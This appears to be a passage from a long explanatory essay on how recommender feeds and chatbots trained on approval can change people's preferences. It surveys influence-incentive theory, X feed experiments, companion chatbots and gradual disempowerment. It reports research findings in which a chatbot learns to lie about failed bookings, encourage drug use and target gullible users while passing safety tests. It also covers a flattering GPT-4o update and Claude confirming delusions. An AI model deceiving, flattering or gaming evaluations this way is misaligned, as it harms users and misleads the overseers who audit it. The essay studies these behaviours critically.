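Any penalty needs a reference point, and choosing one means deciding which of a person's successive preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues built their 2024 model to study that choice. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. In the standard model the reward function stays fixed, so it clearly defines which policy, or way of choosing actions, is best.

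The extended model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a now affects both the next state of the world, s′, and the next cognitive state, θ′, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The reward for a step is R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′), so the same step can have different rewards under different values of θ. In the news example, θ has two values, a taste for varied news and a taste for commentary. If the best policy under one value of θ is not the best under another, the model alone does not determine what the system should do.

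The researchers define influence by comparing the course of θ under a policy with its course if the system did nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective changes the course of θ. They prove that scoring each step by the person's current preferences creates this incentive in some systems. In the simplest case, θ has two possible values and the change cannot be reversed. An incentive then exists over any long enough period if the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it. In the news example, these averages are 0.9 and 0.6.

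Counting a recommender's results over a shorter period rules out slow forms of influence and makes others not worthwhile, but it can also leave out later harms. Clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that counts only the next click has reason to use it, while a system that counts results for longer may not. YouTube explored longer periods partly for this reason.

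The researchers therefore compared eight objectives. In one test case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he would dislike life as a poet.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The person's at that step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
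| Final | The person's at the end | Makes converting Bob pay even in a single step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can keep people as they were, or push Derek into poetry |
| Natural | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that course, and can still push Derek |
| Current, without influence | The person's at that step, provided θ takes its natural course | Often permits only doing nothing |
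| Next step only | The person's now, ignoring the future | Permits clickbait |
| Privileged | Those of one version that designers consider correct | Requires someone to choose that version, and can still push Derek |
| Unanimous | Those of every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Optimizing for users' final preferences is the most open to abuse, because the system can change users until they approve of what it did. Training chatbots on people's approval of finished answers comes close to this objective. Optimizing for initial preferences can also harm users. If Bob already likes conspiracy theories when training starts, the system will keep him that way and draw him back if he loses interest. The same objective changes Derek's preferences by pushing him into poetry, and it keeps him there however unhappy he becomes, because the original Derek would have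 approved.

The unanimous objective allows influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as good as what would have happened had the system done nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other can beat for some versions without being worse for others. A good tutor might pass if no version of the pupil would regret the lessons. But every version the person could become has a veto, including those that only manipulation would produce. A possible Alice who wants fast food could block an assistant from helping the actual Alice keep to her diet.

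These examples prove that each objective fails in some setting, but not that all of them fail on a particular news site. A company could still choose the objective whose failures matter least on its site. That choice is not purely technical, because the company must decide which influence is acceptable or settle for a system that often does nothing. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count.

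### Two experiments on X

Listing posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, is the closest a social media feed can come to doing nothing. Platforms usually rank posts with an algorithm instead. X, formerly Twitter, offers both kinds of feed, and researchers have run two large experiments there without the company's help.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) reports two experiments that changed the order of posts in ranked feeds. The 1,256 participants, all US Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign. A large language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those that expressed at least four.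 After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered the treatment groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved flagged posts down, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other it added flagged posts from participants' own side.

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Each effect is about as large as the change in the national average over three years. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 during the week, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant emotional effects afterwards. They measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so they cannot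 say how long that change lasts.

About 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have guarded against the influence the way users do in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model. The changes did not significantly affect time on the site, reposts or likes, so although the experiment shows that the order of posts can shape people, it gives no evidence that X gains by making them more hostile. Piccardi and colleagues also point out that showing people more content from the other party reduced polarization in one earlier experiment and increased it in another. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation assumed that such content always increases polarization.

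*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Before it began, 76 percent had used the ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the study could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, compared with users who stayed on their original feed.

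| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant except the one on partisanship and polarization, while none of the effects of switching off is significant. Switching on reduced the share of people with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 percentage points. The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more readily than party identity,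 which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained somewhat more conservative posts and fewer than half as many posts from news organizations. Its posts also had nearly five times as many likes, which could explain the higher engagement even if no user had changed. The higher engagement therefore doesn't establish that the algorithm gained by making people more conservative. To detect an influence incentive, researchers would need to find out whether the change in users' opinions led them to use X more.

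### Whether switching off undoes the change

If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the combined measure of attitudes should have fallen by about 0.12. But it rose by 0.02, and with 3,759 people in that part of the study, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of that size. However, the people who switched off had already been using the ranked feed, while those whose opinions the experiment changed had chosen to avoid it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, and the contrast between switching on and switching off remained. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it.

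The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm affects whom people follow. Users who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. Users who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they kept seeing posts from accounts that the algorithm may have led them to.

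This helps interpret earlier null results. During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users saw different political content and engaged less, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. A related experiment on posts from like-minded sources also found no effect, and studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence that these services confine people to their existing views.

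Meta's null results and the lack of any such effect on X count against the claim that ranking quickly and strongly drives polarization. Meta's results are much weaker evidence about how ranking affected people when they first encountered it, because the participants had used the ranked feed before the experiment began. Leaving a platform may have a larger effect, since it also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized.

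The recommender can also preserve a change by itself. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines temporary promotions of a category of content that a platform had rarely shown to some users. These users' responses give the system new data about their tastes, and their feeds stay different after the promotion ends. Someone who wants to return to an earlier feed may therefore have to clear the system's record of their behaviour as well as the list of accounts they follow.

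## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Unlike a recommender system, which chooses among things that other people have made, a chatbot writes its own replies and can fit them to the person it is talking to. Developers train chatbots partly on whether people approve of these replies, which can create the same kind of incentive to influence people as counting clicks. A chatbot can win approval by giving a good answer, but also by flattering the person or changing what they want to hear.

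### People as the breeders

Developers train a language model to predict a huge amount of text. People then compare pairs of its replies, and the developers use these comparisons to train a second program, called a preference model, to predict which reply people would choose. The language model writes more replies, the preference model scores them, and the developers train the language model to write more of the kinds of reply that score high. Some companies add ratings from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

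Users' approval also helps determine which versions of a chatbot a company keeps. The company can try a new version on a few users and, if they like it, release it to everyone else. This selection therefore acts on the AI before it affects users.

Traits that nobody chose can spread in this way as correlated responses. Suppose a developer takes 32 replies to a question and keeps the one with the highest approval score. If scores follow a bell curve, the strength of selection on the score is about 2.1, compared with 1.7 for the foxes. If the correlation between flattery and the score is 0.1, the chosen replies will be about 0.2 standard deviations more flattering than average, even if no rater meant to reward flattery.

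*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, compares the development of AI to domestication. It responds to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and eager to dominate. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for selection. But blind selection favours self-preservation, whereas breeders can favour the opposite, as they did when they bred dogs for meekness and obedience. People still decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, so these systems are domestic by the older definition. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection would become a grave danger if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without supervision. In a later Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry notes that the researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a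 similar line between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios.

Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated AI system need not be safe, since an army could breed one to kill. A chatbot bred to please users poses a less obvious problem, because it can influence the people whose approval shapes it. Boudry and Friederich note that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as manipulating breeders with irresistibly cute looks, but they dismiss such talk as gratuitous. That is reasonable for spaniels, which cannot argue with their breeders. A chatbot's conversations with its users, however, can change their beliefs, habits and expectations. If one version makes people easier to please, it will get better ratings, and its developers will have reason to keep it.

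This can happen even if the chatbot wants nothing. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no drives and so no motive to dominate people. Even if he is right, training a chatbot on users' ratings favors whatever behavior raises the ratings. Heylighen describes the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, which holds that the more people use a measure as a target, the less reliably it measures what they cared about.

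### A demonstration with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of what training on users' ratings can produce. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

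The experiments used four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. In the third, users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of harmful choices and agree with extreme political views.

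The model had mostly learned to exploit what users already liked. The advice setting came closer to creating an incentive to influence users. Those who went ahead with the harmful choice enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation higher, so the model gained by changing what people did. The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. The background text included hints that these users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 percent and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the text contained different clues and didn't describe anyone as gullible.

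Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model that targeted 2 percent of users scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour but improved the test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

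The experiment shows that even a very small minority of users who reward harmful replies could affect what a chatbot learns to do. All the users were simulated, so the results cannot be used to estimate how many real people would reward such replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check.

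The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, including thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to showing that this evidence was misleading.

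Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems.

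The episode is good evidence that users' approval can push a real product towards flattery, though OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its diagnosis an early assessment. It also shows that people can notice such a change and object within days, but they might not have noticed it if OpenAI had spread it over a year of small updates. OpenAI could restore the old model because it had kept it, but restoring it would not undo any beliefs or habits users had picked up in the meantime. Neither account reports whether users had picked up any.

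### Flattery and quarrels

Chatbots kept flattering users after that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the forum had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

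The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. On a seven-point scale, those with an approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those with a disapproving one. They were also half a point less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people read a single reply about an imagined conflict.

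According to an earlier version of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The study had no comparison group with a neutral chatbot or with no chatbot, so some of the difference could arise because criticism made people feel less justified. Nobody had established who was to blame in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The study measured beliefs and intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologized.

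Participants rated the approving chatbot's replies 9 percent higher for quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. People may therefore mistake flattery for good advice and reward it.

### Real conversations with Claude

Experiments cannot show how often such things happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers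 mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. Claude models classified the conversations, and over 95 percent of their severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations about software, which made up about 40 percent of use.

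A rate per conversation is hard to convert into a rate per person. If everyone faced the same risk, someone with three conversations a day would have about 0.8 severe conversations of the most common kind a year. But the risk probably differs greatly between people, in which case many would have none and a few would have a lot. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not count how many people were affected.

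It also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values by following Claude's advice or sending messages it had written. Some of these users regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a conversation may never return to it to say so.

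The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, and users often expressed regret in these conversations. User ratings can therefore warn developers about harm that users notice, but they also reward chatbots for convincing users of something false.

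The effect on training depends on how developers use the ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 questions designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to a correlation close to zero between the score and disempowerment. That is better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but the preference model still did little to select against such replies.

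The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been giving ratings, so the increase is weak evidence that chatbots are changing people.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, that tracked changes in 2,028 British adults. Participants talked with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that alters how it behaves. The warm, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, simulated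 emotions and claimed to have had experiences, while the cold versions were formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version and to discussing either personal matters or politics.

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they like less and less, as in addiction. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

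| What participants reported | Warm minus cold, in points | How the difference changed |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (liking) | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| Good mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Fell |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell |
| Sadness when conversations ended (wanting) | +6.0 | Rose |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after the month |
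| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 | Measured only after the month |

Liking and wanting diverged on average, but the evidence on wanting is weaker. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so part of the rise may be a reaction to the end of the study. When the study ended, 44 percent of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Their odds of doing so were twice as high as those of 1,506 other people who had talked to one only once. However, the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

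Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23 percent, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency. Sorting people by the direction of two trends will put some in every group even if the trends are small or partly due to chance, so the 23 percent is not a rate of addiction. The comparison between versions is more informative. The warm versions added one person to this group for every 23 who used them, or about 4 percentage points. Compared with political conversations with a cold version, personal conversations with a warm one added one person in 11.

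Four weeks of talking to a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Afterward, people who discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who talked to a chatbot only once, so the conversations probably did not harm them but may have taken up time they could have spent better.

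The warm chatbots' advantage in ratings shrank by nearly two-thirds, so in one respect they made people harder to please. A company that trains on ratings of first conversations will overestimate how much people like warmth in the long run. A company that counts return visits could still profit from warmth if people act on their greater wish for AI companionship.

### Whether the changes last

A change in preference is lasting only if it continues after people stop using the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues measured the wish for AI companionship at the end of the four weeks, when participants had just stopped using the chatbot. In the group that had a single conversation, a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on this wish a month later. Cheng and colleagues asked about future use right after the conversation, and Sharma and colleagues did not track users across conversations. None of these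 studies establishes that a chatbot has permanently changed what people want.

Evidence on AI companions covers longer periods but is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. The trial was small and could have missed modest effects, but it counts against the idea that companions are addictive for most people.

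*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a chatbot character service, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, partly because these users had less contact with people. This fits the worry that chatbots displace friends, but the study did not randomly assign chatbot use, so people who were already losing touch with friends may have turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also missed the second survey.

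Even small effects could matter because many people use chatbots this way. In Kirk and colleagues' representative sample of British adults, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 12 percent of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or guidance.

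### Who was affected and who resisted

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval had similar effects on people with different personalities and backgrounds, but a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective or had a positive attitude towards AI. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not protect them, nor did giving the advice a neutral, machine-like tone.

Among Claude's users, false beliefs and regretted actions were more common where people treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it. Many of these users had asked for the responses they received, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few pushed back. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed heavy reliance on Claude, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which heavy, emotionally dependent use worsened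 loneliness, particularly for people without strong human support, though AI companions can also relieve loneliness by making isolated people feel heard.

Other people may protect against flattery partly by offering a different point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that the approving chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in a quarrel or take their view into account. A friend who knows both sides can explain that view.

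In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants liked the warmest version of the model less than a moderately warm one and became less attached to it. This dislike of excessive warmth may not protect users if developers select for approval, because developers would drop the versions that put people off and keep the moderately warm ones, to which participants became most attached. On the researchers' scale, which runs from 0 for the unaltered model to 1 for the warmest version, attachment was highest at about 0.5. The median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, and models had been getting warmer since 2023.

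## Economies, states and cultures that need people less

Economies and states need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and officials. This gives people influence over them, which people could lose if AI made them less necessary. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could then permanently lose control of their societies, even if no AI system seized power and every system did what its operator asked.

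The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because an institution that needs people's work and consent has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably willing. If AI supplies the work, this unplanned influence fades. Deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike does little harm to a company that can replace the strikers. Companies and states would still seek profit and power, but they would no longer need to serve people to get either. As people lost influence in the economy, the state or culture, they would then lose it faster in the other two.

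### Why institutions have served people

Most of the American economy is still people working for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Their co-author David Duvenaud said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to respond less to their citizens' wishes.

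A state's need for its people's work cannot fully explain their influence. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work. But Norway built its institutions while it still depended on its citizens' labour, and pensioners live among working relatives who expect to retire themselves. No state has yet had to decide how to treat a population whose work it hardly needs. It is therefore plausible that people's influence depends on being needed, but the past cannot show how much of it they would keep if they were not.

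### What AI replaces

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, including the work they would otherwise move to. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. OpenAI, for example, reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. Software is less able to replace people in nursing, plumbing or jobs where customers want to deal with a person, however easily it can be copied.

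Competition would push companies to hand over decisions as well as tasks to AI, because companies that wait for human approval would be slower. People might also stop training for an occupation before AI can do it, because they expect that it will. The resulting shortage of skilled people would give employers another reason to automate.

The steady share of income going to labour shows that people have kept their economic role through a century of automation, but it is a poor early warning that they are losing it. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. They therefore propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make.

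People may lose influence even while they still have jobs. Sharma and colleagues, who found people handing over personal decisions in conversations with Claude, expect human workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams could win by working faster, even if their results fit people's values less well. For example, a newspaper might keep its reporters but have an AI system choose their subjects and write most of their sentences.

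People might not feel the decline at first. Duvenaud thinks the average person could live very comfortably for a long time as goods and services became cheaper. The danger would come later, when the machine economy had grown so large that people had to compete with it for land or energy.

### Owners, voters and conflict

People could lose their jobs and still own the machines that replaced them. Pensioners already live on savings, and AI advisers could invest those savings as skilfully as anyone else's. If the economy grew a hundredfold, even a small stake in it could make its owner rich.

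Duvenaud replies with the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution but largely missed out on the new wealth. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. Unlike a worker, someone who lives entirely on investments cannot earn more if they lose their savings. Ownership also protects only owners, so everyone else would need the state to tax AI profits and share them out. Duvenaud concedes that people might keep a small share of the wealth forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument.

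Sharing out AI profits would help people economically, but it would also weaken their position with the state. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies and paid its citizens an income, they would rely on it for money even as it had less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of attempt to repair the economy shifting the burden.

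In the discussion of *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), an essay by Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader in Belgium objects that citizens would still have votes. The reader argues that the police would intervene if someone tried to take the reader's savings, and that a government that stopped paying welfare to the destitute would lose the next election. On this view, people could lose their protection only through a coup or a cancelled election, which AI safety researchers were already worried about.

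Elections can continue while voters' choices narrow. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, and foreign competition might prevent any party from slowing automation. Duvenaud also imagines a country where 30 or 40 percent of people have no job and plenty of time to protest. Its government might restrict protest to avoid collapse, and it would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. But people are likely to notice and resist such open repression.

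The history of monarchy supports the same point. Duvenaud uses kings who became figureheads as an example of owners who lost control, but Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed before later kings gave way peacefully. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out this kind of conflict. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that limits it, such as organized opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

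This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. The links between institutions can also work in people's favour, as when voters make a government regulate companies. But people need leverage to oppose the decline, and they have more of it while companies and armies still rely on them. If Jedlička is right that conflict will come, its outcome may depend on whether it comes before that reliance ends.

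### Loyal AI delegates

Another proposal is to give everyone a loyal AI representative that can negotiate, read contracts and keep up with faster institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing such representatives. But Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks they would not be enough, because companies and states would have AI representatives too.

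A person who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still people, whom another person can sometimes outwit. If both sides used AI, the company could buy far more computing power and might win much more reliably. Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how such differences would affect negotiations. Even if both sides had equally capable systems, a company could make its AI delegates share information and follow one strategy. Millions of people with their own delegates and different aims would find it harder to act together.

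Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to strengthen its citizens. This condition is hard to meet because the state is one of the institutions at risk. Unions and consumer associations show that individuals can sometimes organize without a state, and delegates might make this easier. Delegates would help most if people could instruct them to bargain jointly.

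### Ideas that spread through AI

Money and votes protect people only if people use them for their own good, and culture influences what they consider good. Culture changes by a kind of selection, in which people alter ideas, pass them on, and keep some versions longer than others. Until recently, every step relied on human minds, which limited the ideas that could spread. Kulveit's essay gives the example of a Black Forest cake recipe, which people would not pass on if it were millions of words long or killed whoever made it.

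AI can now take part in each step. Language models produce new versions of ideas when they write, and they transmit ideas when they answer questions, usually by rewording them instead of copying them exactly. AI systems also select ideas when they rank posts, summarize articles and choose what to recommend. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The tip came from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and other AI systems later cited the article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue, so the tip survived even though hardly anyone would have kept it for its taste.

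An invented example shows why the route matters. Suppose that an idea harms people who act on it, so that each copy held by a person leads to only 0.8 new copies a month. Each copy in text that AI systems write and read leads to 1.2. If a share w of all copies is in such text, the total changes each month by a factor of

0.8 × (1 − w) + 1.2 × w

The idea spreads once w passes one half. When w is a quarter, the factor is 0.9 and the idea dies out, while at three quarters the factor is 1.1 and it spreads. The idea is equally bad for people in both cases.

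The essay's main historical example is the cattle killing by the Xhosa people of southern Africa. In 1856, during an epidemic among their cattle, a young woman named Nongqawuse prophesied that their ancestors would return and drive out the British if the Xhosa killed their herds and destroyed their grain. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The belief did not survive the disaster. Kulveit compares it to a disease that kills its hosts too quickly to spread. A virus that lives mainly in one species can be deadly to another because it can survive without the second species. Kulveit argues that if ideas persisted mainly in AI systems, harm to people would no longer stop those ideas from spreading.

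Readers of the essay object that more than nine million Xhosa are alive today, so the belief died out mainly because survivors stopped believing it, which is a gentler form of selection than the death of its believers. They add that most of the world's ideas can spread without any Xhosa people, yet those ideas have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa. An idea that does not need people may evolve neither to help nor to harm them. This objection weakens the comparison with a deadly virus. People can still be in danger when they and AI systems need the same resources, just as a developer who has no grudge against birds may still cut down their forest.

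Kulveit thinks people are less likely to destroy themselves en masse than to adopt ideas that persuade them to spend their resources on spreading those ideas through AI. His examples include the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors. Because people would accept such ideas willingly, their votes and property would not protect them. One critic replies that people have always spent their resources badly, and that bad choices influenced by AI would differ only in degree.

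People also have some advantages in this contest. They own the AI systems that write most AI text, and they may prefer stories and arguments that favor human interests. But the companies that own these systems compete for attention, and most people's ownership gives them no say in what the systems write. Societies took decades to learn to recognize spam and online propaganda, and AI could produce and test new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them.

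### Words that people picked up from ChatGPT

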